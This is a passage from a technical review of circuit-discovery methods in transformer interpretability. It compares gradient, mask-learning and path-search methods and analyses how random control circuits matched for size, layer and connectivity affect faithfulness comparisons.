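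A gradient is only reliable for small changes. Suppose an edge carries a single number *a* and the loss is −min(*a*, 1), which stays at −1 once *a* exceeds 1. If *a* is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0. But the gradient at *a* = 2 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) to correct this. It averages the gradient over *m* blends of the corrupted input embeddings *x*′ and the clean ones *x*:

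(*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ)ᵀ · (1/*m*) Σ ∇ᵥ*L*( *x*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′) ), for *k* = 1 to *m*

In the example, if *m* is 5 and *a* rises evenly with the blend, *a* takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so its average is −0.4. Multiplying that average by the change in *a*, 0 − 2 = −2, gives a score of 0.8, close to the true value of 1. Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

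On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than, and at least 0.2 on a task of naming a capital's country. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built by testing each edge directly soon passed 0.8.

### Why high-scoring edges can lead nowhere

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge in the intact model, where all its neighbours are present. The simplest way to turn the scores into a circuit is to take the *n* edges with the highest absolute scores. Using absolute scores allows the circuit to include components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. This rule does not ensure that the chosen edges connect to one another.

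EAP is likely to leave gaps at components that have far more edges on one side than the other. If a component were linear, its incoming edges would have the same total score as its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a layer 11 head has 432 incoming edges but only two outgoing ones, to its own layer's MLP and to the output. If all the scores had the same sign, its average outgoing edge would score 216 times as high as its average incoming edge, so a ranking would tend to select the outgoing edges and leave the head without input. A layer 0 head has the opposite problem, with three incoming edges and 409 outgoing ones. Real heads are not linear and their scores are uneven, so this is only a tendency.

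Hanna and colleagues partly deal with the problem by removing every component that lacks an incoming or an outgoing edge after the edges have been selected, and repeating this until no such components are left. Every remaining component lies on a complete path, because following its edges backwards always leads to the input and following them forwards always leads to the output. If the selected edges contain no complete path, the procedure removes every component.

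They also select the edges in a way that avoids half the dead ends, by growing the circuit from the output:

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
2. List the unused edges that lead into any node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, together with the node it comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has *n* edges.

Every edge added this way has a route to the output, but the search may use up its *n* edges before it has connected every node to the input. Growing the circuit forwards from the input could instead leave some nodes unconnected to the output. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best circuit connected at both ends is NP-hard. If so, an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

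In their test of subject–verb agreement, the model has to continue a phrase such as "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb that agrees with "keys". When EAP selected 100 or 200 edges, so many heads lacked inputs that removing the dead ends removed the entire circuit. EAP's circuits remained completely unfaithful until it selected 1,000 edges, of which 807 survived, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. The other methods avoided this failure by giving a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP.

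Broken paths are certainly the reason the circuits with 100 and 200 edges failed, but they do not explain the result at around 250 edges. There, EAP's circuit overlapped more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from direct edge tests, yet it was much less faithful. After dead ends were removed, whatever remained of EAP's circuit was connected. Hanna and colleagues think it was probably still missing the edge to the first MLP. If so, it had complete paths but lacked the information that later components needed.

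### What overlap with a known circuit showed

In 2024, researchers often judged a discovery method by how much of a manually found circuit it recovered. Hanna and colleagues showed that year that this could be badly misleading. The smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0, and the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 per cent. Such circuits may lack the edges that connect the right nodes, or have those edges but lack one crucial input.

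They also tested circuits from one task on other tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task, probably mostly because the category circuit was much larger. Over all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), but the correlation is least useful for pairs with moderate overlap, where a prediction would be most valuable.

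### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, chooses all the edges together. It gives the edge from *j* to *i* a mask *z*ⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and feeds component *i* the sum

Σ [ *z*ⱼᵢ · *y*ⱼ + (1 − *z*ⱼᵢ) · *ỹ*ⱼ ]

over all earlier components *j*, where *y*ⱼ is the current output of *j* and *ỹ*ⱼ its corrupted output. This is the same sum as in the edge-level test, except that an edge can be partly kept. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, while a penalty pushes the proportion of removed edges towards a target. At the end of training, masks above a cutoff become 1 and the rest become 0.

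The loss has no term for connectivity, but it discourages disconnected edges. An edge has no effect if it leaves a component that receives no clean signal or enters a component with no path to the output. The penalty still counts such edges, so removing them lowers the loss. The final rounding could still break a path that depended on an edge whose mask value was below the cutoff.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4 per cent of the edges, and each run used one H100 GPU.

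| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than choosing between the two names at random, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69. This version of EAP kept the top-scoring edges, so broken paths may explain some of its very poor result, but the comparison does not show how much.

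Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. On CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated Boolean expressions with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. Each run on this model used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, extended the idea to individual weights. Their method, DiscoGP, learns one set of masks for edges and another for the weights inside components. Its loss has three terms, which reward the circuit for matching the model's prediction, reward the rest of the model for doing no better than chance, and penalise the circuit's size. They state that the objective ignores connectivity. After training, they search the graph and delete anything that cannot be reached from both the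 input and the output.

On IOI, DiscoGP's circuit predicted the right name every time with 2.03 per cent of the edges and 1.79 per cent of the weights. A version that masked only edges also scored 100 per cent, keeping 2.97 per cent of the edges. An ACDC circuit with 2.45 per cent of the edges scored 51.6 per cent, which is about chance. But this test set the excluded signals to zero, whereas ACDC had selected its edges by patching in corrupted signals, so its circuits were tested under a different ablation from the one used to choose them.

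Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation by arguing that patching is too lenient. In IOI, the clean and corrupted signals on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, which they take to mean that information about the task may leak through excluded edges. The similarity alone does not establish this, because most of what two nearly identical sentences share is irrelevant to which name is right. Also, under patching, a circuit with no complete path gives exactly the corrupted output, however similar the signals are.

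Masking weights changes what the kept components compute, so the edges of the joint circuit no longer carry the model's original signals. The edges-only result is therefore more relevant to path preservation.

### Searching for whole paths

Brunello and colleagues make connectivity part of the search. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), scores one complete path at a time. For a path from the input *a* through components *b* and *c* to the output, it computes

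Δ*a* = *f*ₐ(*x*′ₐ) − *f*ₐ(*x*ₐ)

Δ*b* = *f*_b(*x*_b + Δ*a*) − *f*_b(*x*_b)

Δ*c* = *f*_c(*x*_c + Δ*b*) − *f*_c(*x*_c)

where each *x* is a component's normal input, *x*′ₐ is the counterfactual input, and each *f* is the function the component computes. Every component on the path receives its usual input plus the change passed down from the one before. IPE adds the last change to the final residual stream and measures the effect on the prediction. Components off the path never receive the change, so the score belongs to this path alone.

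The search starts at the logits and extends paths backwards, one component at a time. It drops a partial path when its effect falls below a threshold, assuming that no extension will have a larger effect than the partial path. This assumption can fail when two extensions have large but opposite effects, because their combined effect may fall below the threshold. Paths that reach the embeddings are complete by construction.

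With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, IPE's circuit contained 97.5 per cent of the nodes in Wang and colleagues' manual IOI circuit but only 47.6 per cent of the edges connecting them. Lowering the threshold recovers more of the edges, but the number of paths to evaluate, and so the amount of computation, grows exponentially. Brunello and colleagues consider the current version of IPE unsuitable for much larger models.

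Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, start from circuits that another method has already found and look for the paths within them that serve a particular skill. An MLP makes this difficult because it is nonlinear, so its response to two signals together differs from the sum of its responses to each. They handle this with a correction term:

mlp(*a* + *x*) = mlp(*a*) + mlp(*x*) + correction

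This method splits each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts: the unchanged input, the 12 heads, the MLP, 12 combinations of a head followed by the MLP, two correction terms and a bias. It then runs ACDC on batches of ten prompts and on two altered versions of each batch. One version keeps the background text but removes the skill, and the other keeps only what can be predicted from the last token. A skill path is one that often appears in the circuits for the original prompts but not in those for the altered ones.

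Chen and colleagues tested the paths by removing them from the circuits and checking how often the original prediction stayed the same. Removing 50 random paths left between 46 and 62 per cent of predictions unchanged, and removing 500 left between 18 and 30 per cent. Removing the 325 to 622 paths of any one skill left at most 8 per cent. The skill paths clearly matter more than random ones. But removing one skill's paths did nearly as much damage on prompts for the other skills, so the test does not show that the paths are specific to a skill. Chen and colleagues explain some of this by arguing that complex skills contain simpler ones.

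They also acknowledge that skill paths alone cannot reproduce the model's output. A skill path can be any directed chain inside a circuit, such as one from layer 1 to layer 2 to layer 6, and need not begin at the embeddings or end at the logits, so it may be a connected piece of a path without satisfying structural path preservation. The number of model runs in a search round grows with the square of the number of layers times the number of components per layer. For GPT-2 small this is (12 × 29)², or about 121,000 runs, ignoring any constant factor.

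### The same edge at different tokens

Most of these methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions and then keep or drop the edge everywhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes two ways this can go wrong. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and is dropped. An edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small on IOI, allowing scores to cancel across positions replaced 17 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, while using a different sample of prompts replaced about 4 per cent.

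The paper's method, PEAP, extends EAP by scoring each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections inside a head that carry information between positions. To score a key connection, it replaces the key vector at one earlier position with its corrupted value, recomputes the head's attention and output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. It treats queries and values the same way. PEAP then grows a circuit backwards from the logits at the last token and deletes every node that has no path from an embedding. The surviving paths are complete and run through specific tokens, so the graph can represent the error of keeping the right head at the wrong position.

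On Greater-Than, PEAP's positional circuits were as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit must include each edge at every position, even where it has no effect. The positional circuits also reached high faithfulness at smaller sizes on IOI, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B.

Treating edges at different token positions separately makes the graph much bigger. Llama-3-8B has nearly 26 million positional edges on IOI prompts, but with gradients there is no need to test them one by one. Prompts of different lengths also need a scheme that assigns tokens to matching roles, so that "war" in one sentence lines up with "Black Plague" in another. A language model can write this scheme. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemes, provided the language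 model was given information about which tokens the target model relied on.

### How the methods compare on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares discovery methods on the same models and tasks. It scores each method on task performance (higher is better) and distance from the model (lower is better), the two measures described earlier. Brunello and colleagues reported the following leaderboard scores in November 2025, with performance first and distance second.

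| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of each edge | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| UGS, a mask-learning method | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients on whole nodes | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.18 |
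| IPE with counterfactual inputs | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

On GPT-2 small, five of the methods are within 0.01 of each other on distance, so this task no longer distinguishes them. On Qwen-2.5, EAP-IG comes closest to the model on both tasks and does much better than testing each edge directly. This is surprising because gradient methods are meant to approximate that direct test. Exact scores for single edges evidently do not guarantee a good set of edges, since the effect of one edge depends on which others are present.

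IPE, the only method in the table that searches for complete paths, is among the best on GPT-2 small but not far above random on Qwen-2.5. Brunello and colleagues think it found too few edges in the larger model. These results don't cleanly test whether keeping whole paths helps, because the benchmark evaluates a ranking of edges and neither of its measures directly rewards connectivity. To produce that ranking, Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths that contain it.

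### How much the circuits vary

A method can return different circuits for the same task when small details of the search change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They began each search with 30 edges and raised the number, up to 2,000, until the selection contained a path from input to output, so all the circuits they compared were connected.

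| Change to the prompts | Average IoU between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Generating new sets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the model make different predictions. Two circuits with the same number of edges share about 72 per cent of them if their IoU is 0.561, and about 88 per cent if it is 0.790. The error for paraphrasing is low partly because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, a task with very high errors, at least in the Llama model for which they give a breakdown.

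For the instruction-tuned Llama, they also varied the scoring method, the way of combining scores and the type of ablation, which produced seven circuits for each task. The IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges, and their IoU with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. With so few edges, replacing one edge changes the IoU considerably.

The five IOI circuits that used corrupted-prompt patching all had an error of 0.69, even though they ranged from 3 to 12 edges and some had few edges in common. On Greater-Than, the corresponding five all had an error of 0.20. The two other types of ablation gave different errors. The errors probably matched under corrupted-prompt patching because circuits this small hardly moved the output away from the ablated model's, whichever edges they contained. If so, these circuits have a complete path from input to output that carries almost nothing useful.

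Larger circuits can differ in their edges and still match the model about equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points, without encouraging the resulting circuits to differ. On IOI, the circuits had pairwise IoUs between about 0.52 and 0.64, so roughly a quarter of the edges in one circuit were missing from another. Their KL divergences from the model all fell between about 0.27 and 0.30. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant.

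Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the EAP-IG formula. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation moved by the same amount at every step between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that actually occurs at that step:

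Σ ( ∂*M*/∂*a* at step *k* ) · (*a*ₖ₊₁ − *a*ₖ)

Here *M* is the task score and *a* is the activation. They prove that when several branches simply add up, as they do in the residual stream, the CEAP score always ranks them by how much corrupting each one changes the result, while the EAP-IG score can get the order wrong. When they repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and the two methods' circuits were about equally faithful.

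Wu and colleagues regard variation in faithfulness between prompts as mostly harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes extreme when the model's effect is small. If the circuit's effect exceeds the model's by 0.3, faithfulness is 1.1 when the model's effect is 3.0 and 4 when the model's effect is 0.1.

They give more weight to differences between sentence templates. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates split into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found much higher overlap between paraphrased sets, but they built each circuit from scores averaged over many prompts, which can hide such differences. If different templates do use different edges, a circuit built from average scores may contain complete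 paths for one template and only fragments for another.

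## Random circuits matched for size and position

A circuit's faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how a random circuit would score. Researchers therefore draw random circuits with the same number of edges or heads, sometimes from the same layers. Neither control guarantees that a random circuit contains a path from input to output. If the circuits are very sparse, the comparison may show only that the proposed circuit is connected and the random ones are not.

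### How many paths a random circuit has

The earlier estimate of 0.45 complete paths, for a random 1 per cent of GPT-2 small's edges, extends to any density. Suppose each edge survives with probability *p*, independently of the others. A layer's heads have 36 inputs between them, and each input has an edge from every earlier node. On average, the heads add 36*p* new routes for every route to those nodes, which multiplies the total by 1 + 36*p*. The layer's MLP has one edge from every node before it, so it multiplies the total by 1 + *p*. The output also has one edge from each node, which multiplies the total by *p*.

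After 12 layers, the expected number of complete paths is

*p* [ (1 + 36*p*)(1 + *p*) ]¹²

Setting *p* to 1 gives 74¹², the number of paths in the whole model. Many paths share edges, so they do not survive independently, but the expected number of surviving paths is still the sum of their survival probabilities.

| Edges kept | Approximate number | Expected complete paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.04 |
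| 1% | 325 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 650 | 17 |
| 3% | 975 | 280 |

The probability that a circuit has at least one path cannot exceed the expected number of paths. At a density of 0.5 per cent, therefore, at least 96 per cent of random circuits have no path. At 1 per cent, at least 55 per cent have none, and the share is probably closer to 75 per cent because a circuit with one path often has several that overlap. At 3 per cent, more than 90 per cent of random circuits should have a path.

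An edge-level circuit with no path scores exactly 0 under resampling, so very sparse random circuits often fail because they lack a path, whichever components they include. Whether this affects a comparison depends on the size of the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses versions of the published circuits with 963 edges for IOI and 235 for Greater-Than. Random sets of 963 edges would have about 256 paths on average, but random sets of 235 edges would have 0.13, so at least 87 per cent of the smaller sets would be disconnected.

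*MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement learning agents to find circuits, compares its results with a random subgraph of the same size. The random subgraph is unfaithful, so the paper concludes that the particular edges matter and not just their number. That is true, but in a sparse circuit the edges might matter only because they connect to each other. Each of the 75 circuits that Makou and colleagues tested outperformed 100 random edge sets, which they also describe as matched for size.

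### Random circuits that are always connected

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoided this problem by building random circuits out of complete paths. They tested six known circuits:

- Two came from small transformers that Tracr, a compiler, had produced from known programs. One program computes the proportion of "x" tokens so far, and the other reverses a short sequence.
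- The induction circuit came from a model with two layers and no MLPs.
- The Docstring circuit came from a model with four layers and no MLPs. It predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The IOI and Greater-Than circuits came from GPT-2 small.

They first applied three strict tests, each based on a property that an ideal circuit would have.

The equivalence test compares the circuit with the whole model on each prompt. If the two are equivalent, the circuit should score higher on about half of the prompts, and Shi and colleagues accepted 40 to 60 per cent. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically related to the intact model's. If they are, the remaining model still has some information about the task.

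The minimality test is used to find edges that the circuit does not need. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new edges and records how much the score changes. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times shows how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. Removing any edge in the original circuit should change the score more than at least 90 per cent of these removals do, and the circuit fails if even one edge clearly falls short.

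| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both programs | identical scores | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |

The paper's main results list the Docstring circuit as minimal, but according to its appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of the Docstring edges stood out from the random ones. Shi and colleagues also removed edges one at a time, least important first. The Greater-Than circuit could lose about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit about 20 per cent, without becoming much less faithful.

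These tests compare a circuit with an ideal. The sufficiency test compares it with random circuits, which Shi and colleagues built as follows:

1. Start with an empty circuit.
2. Take a random walk through the model from the embeddings to the logits, and add every edge on the route.
3. Repeat until the circuit has at least *k* edges.

They drew 100 such circuits for each value of *k* and measured the squared gap between each circuit's score and the model's, averaged over prompts. To pass, the known circuit's probability of beating a random one had to be significantly above 90 per cent. With 100 draws and a 5 per cent significance level, it had to beat at least 96 of the random circuits.

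The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges. The induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30 per cent of the edges.

Every random circuit had an intact path, and the large ones had a very large number. If edges survive independently, a circuit with 90 per cent of the edges in GPT-2 small has about 3.8 × 10²¹ complete paths, or 14 per cent of the model's total. The circuits that did worse in the comparison therefore had plenty of connections, which is good evidence that structural path preservation is far from enough for faithfulness.

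Large random circuits probably fail because they leave out important edges. The version of the Greater-Than circuit that Shi and colleagues tested has 262 edges. If a random circuit includes each edge with probability 0.9, it includes all 262 about once in 10¹² draws, and all of the more important half about once in a million. A random circuit might still work without a few of these edges, but Shi and colleagues found that its chance of matching the known circuit roughly followed its chance of containing that circuit.

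The test does not match random circuits by layer. Shi and colleagues do not describe how the walk picks each step, but a walk that chooses uniformly among the outgoing edges skips about half of the remaining layers each time. In GPT-2 small, it would typically reach the output in four or five steps, whereas the average path has about 19 edges. Circuits built this way would contain more late edges than a uniform sample, especially when they are small.

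### Removing the circuit instead of keeping it

The partial-necessity test instead checks whether removing the known circuit damages the model more than removing a random circuit of the same size does. Shi and colleagues again built the random circuits from complete paths.

On all four natural tasks (those other than the two Tracr programs), removing the known circuit did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn only from edges outside it. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and so could include some of the known circuit's edges, the result still held for induction, IOI and Greater-Than but not for Docstring.

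On IOI and Greater-Than, Shi and colleagues found that removing the known circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when they used signals from a corrupted prompt, but not with zero ablation. A possible reason is that corrupting every edge gives the model's ordinary output on the corrupted prompt, while corrupting only some edges gives the remaining components conflicting signals. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

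Removal also provides less information about paths than the sufficiency test does. Removing a small circuit leaves most of the model's paths intact, so the result mainly shows how well the rest of the model performs without that circuit's signals.

### Random edges in a larger model

A larger model has more edges per node, so its random circuits become connected at lower densities. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, has 16 layers of 32 heads and 386,713 edges. The formula for the expected number of paths becomes

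*p* [ (1 + 96*p*)(1 + *p*) ]¹⁶

A random circuit with 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the total, would have about 6,400 complete paths on average. A random circuit in GPT-2 small would have fewer than two at the same density.

Their method scores edges using the question and nine paraphrases of it, builds a circuit from each set of scores and keeps the most faithful of the ten. They measure faithfulness as

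1 − min( | (full score − circuit score) / (full score − corrupted score) |, 1 )

so 1 is a perfect match, and a circuit scores 0 if it is at least as far from the model as the corrupted run is. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, circuits of 5,000 edges scored about 0.6.

The random baseline is the best of ten random edge sets of the same size. This is a fair comparison because the method being tested also picks the best of ten. On the astronomy questions, the random circuits stayed near 0.2 until they had more than 50,000 edges. At that size, the expected number of paths is about 10¹⁸. A missing path therefore cannot explain why random circuits of 5,000 to 50,000 edges did so badly.

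Wu and Barez matched their random circuits for size but not layer, so some of the gap could come from the random circuits having too many edges in the wrong layers. When they applied EAP-IG, a standard method, to one astronomy question at a time, its circuits did no better than random ones until they had about 100,000 edges.

### Random heads from the same layers

Control sets are easier to match for path count in experiments with whole attention heads than in edge-level experiments. In GPT-2 small, a path has 37 ways past the heads in each layer, and three of them go through any given head. Removing any one head therefore leaves 34/37 of the model's paths, or 92 per cent, and removing two from the same layer leaves 31/37. If a control set has the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, removing either leaves exactly the same number of paths, so any difference in the result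 must come from what the heads do.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, borrowed the sufficiency test from Shi and colleagues but drew random attention heads from the whole model instead of matching layers, repeating the draw ten times. Their IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than 80 per cent of random circuits with up to about 60 per cent of the model's heads, although the Greater-Than circuit had only 5.5 per cent of the heads. Their Docstring circuit was more faithful than 80 per cent of random circuits with up to 80 per cent of the heads. They ablated only attention heads, so in GPT-2 small every random circuit still had paths from input to output through the MLPs.

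Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared a chosen set of attention heads with random sets matched for size and layer. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four common words, which GPT-2 small did correctly on 99.5 per cent of prompts. Huang set each of the model's 144 heads to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The chosen set was the five heads with the largest effects on one half of the prompts: 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. Huang then compared this set with 1,000 random sets on the other half.

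| Heads removed | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Middle 90% of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 | – |
| Random, same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |
| Random, any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |

None of the 1,000 sets in either control group matched the result for the chosen heads. Each figure is an average over heads removed one at a time, so every removal left the same proportion of paths, 92 per cent. An eightfold difference remained with size, layer and number of paths held equal.

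This does not establish that the five heads form a copying circuit. Four of them are in the first two layers, where removing a head might disrupt the model's predictions on many kinds of text. Huang tested this with arithmetic prompts and found that the chosen heads mattered somewhat more for copying than for arithmetic, but this gap was not significantly larger than the gap for random heads (*p* = 0.078). The result was weaker in a larger repeat (*p* = 0.274). Huang used only zero ablation, which can itself disrupt the model.

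*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses a stricter control for a group of copying heads, replacing each head with another from the same layer that has similar observable properties. In a publicly released model with 160 million parameters, the selected heads had an effect of +1.092 on prompts with two names, while the effects of 200 matched sets ranged from −0.023 to +0.056. In a second model of the same size, which the researchers trained separately, the gap was narrower, and the selected heads were not clearly separated from the best matched set.

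Same-layer controls can be weak when the layer is critical. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) selected groups of heads by their attention patterns in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models, each with about a billion active parameters. Xu replaced the outputs of each group's heads with their averages, then compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from doing the same to ten random groups of the same size in the same layers.

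| Task and model | Loss from chosen heads (percentage points) | Average loss from random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Pythia | 69 | 0.0 |
| IOI, name movers, OLMoE | 18 | 0.5 |
| IOI, S-inhibition heads, OLMo | 32 | 6.6 |
| Continuing a sequence, OLMo | 81 | 57.5 |
| Continuing a sequence, OLMoE | 2 | 21.3 |

In the fourth row, the chosen heads were in layer 0, which processes the input embeddings directly. Random heads from that layer did almost as much damage as the chosen ones, which makes the 81-point loss much less impressive. In the last row, the random heads did more damage on average than the chosen ones.

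The number of random draws matters too. For the S-inhibition heads in OLMo, Xu first drew a single control group, whose removal raised accuracy by 5 points. Over ten draws, removal lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 57 per cent of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3 per cent. The prompts or the scoring probably differed in some important way, so there is reason to be cautious about the IOI rows.

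### Moving a circuit into another model

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, compared circuit heads with random heads by copying the heads into another model and then training that model. The results measure how much the copied heads help a model learn, not how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model it came from.

They used a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters and 12 heads in each layer. The experiment had four steps:

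1. Train a donor model on 100 million words of English.
2. Copy some of its components into a model whose other weights are random. The new model also gets new embeddings, a new output layer and a new tokenizer.
3. Train the new model on 30 million words of different English text.
4. Measure its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and compare it with two other models after the same training. One started from the donor's whole body of heads and MLPs, and the other started from random weights.

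The model started from the donor reached a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 88.4 for the one started from random weights. Fittschen and colleagues expressed every other result as a share of this gain. They also did the reverse experiment, keeping the rest of the donor and replacing the chosen components with random weights before training.

The circuit consisted of two previous-token heads and four induction heads, supported by layer 0. The random heads came from the same layers of the donor as the circuit heads.

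| Components | Gain when copied into a random model | Gain left when randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 alone | 14% | 30% |
| Layer 0 and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads, without layer 0 | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads, without layer 0 | −12% | 97% |

The circuit heads added 65 percentage points to what layer 0 achieved alone, and the random heads added 23. The two sets of heads were matched in size and layer. They also had the same connectivity, because every version of the model kept all its edges. The difference came from the heads' weights, which determine what the heads can compute and pass on.

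The results with random weights in layer 0 show that a path can be intact but useless. The circuit heads were still connected to the embeddings through layer 0, but their contribution fell to 15 per cent, little more than layer 0 achieved without them.

Fittschen and colleagues traced much of this dependence to one signal. The MLP in layer 0 adds a nearly constant vector at every position, and the previous token heads use it to attend by position alone. When they set this MLP's output to zero in the donor, one such head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they instead replaced the output with its average, which preserves the constant and removes everything else, the head's attention to that token was 1.00. The circuit cannot work without this constant, even though it contains no information about the particular text.

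A hand-built circuit that used statistics from the donor but none of its weights produced 102 per cent of the gain, so reproducing the function of these components was enough.

Training can repair or replace the copied parts, so the 37 per cent for random heads may partly reflect how easily the new model learned to use them. The result comes from only one architecture and one amount of training. After 300 million words, the donor's advantage over a random start was too small to distinguish from noise.

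### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment on transformer circuits appears to match size and layer and vary only connectivity. The nearest studies control for different things.

| Study | Random comparison | Size matched | Layer matched | Connectivity matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, sufficiency | Keep complete paths | No, varied | No | Every circuit connected |
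| *MechRL* | Keep a random subgraph | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wu and Barez | Keep random edges | Yes | No | Not enforced, but paths very likely from 5,000 edges |
| Hsu and colleagues | Keep random heads | No, varied | No | Paths through MLPs always present |
| Huang | Remove one head at a time | Yes | Yes | Same number of paths |
| *Copying Before Suppression* | Intervene on similar heads | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
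| Xu | Remove a group of heads | Yes | Yes | Same number of paths |
| Fittschen and colleagues | Copy heads, then train | Yes | Yes | All connections present |

The studies by Huang, Xu, and Fittschen and colleagues come closest to the reverse of the missing experiment, since they hold the number of paths fixed and change which heads they use. Together they give fairly strong evidence that what the heads compute matters a great deal, but they cannot show how much connectivity matters because they don't vary it.

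Rearranging a circuit's edges until no complete path remained would reduce its score to 0 under resampling. It is an open question how the score would change if the circuit stayed connected but its components exchanged signals with different components.

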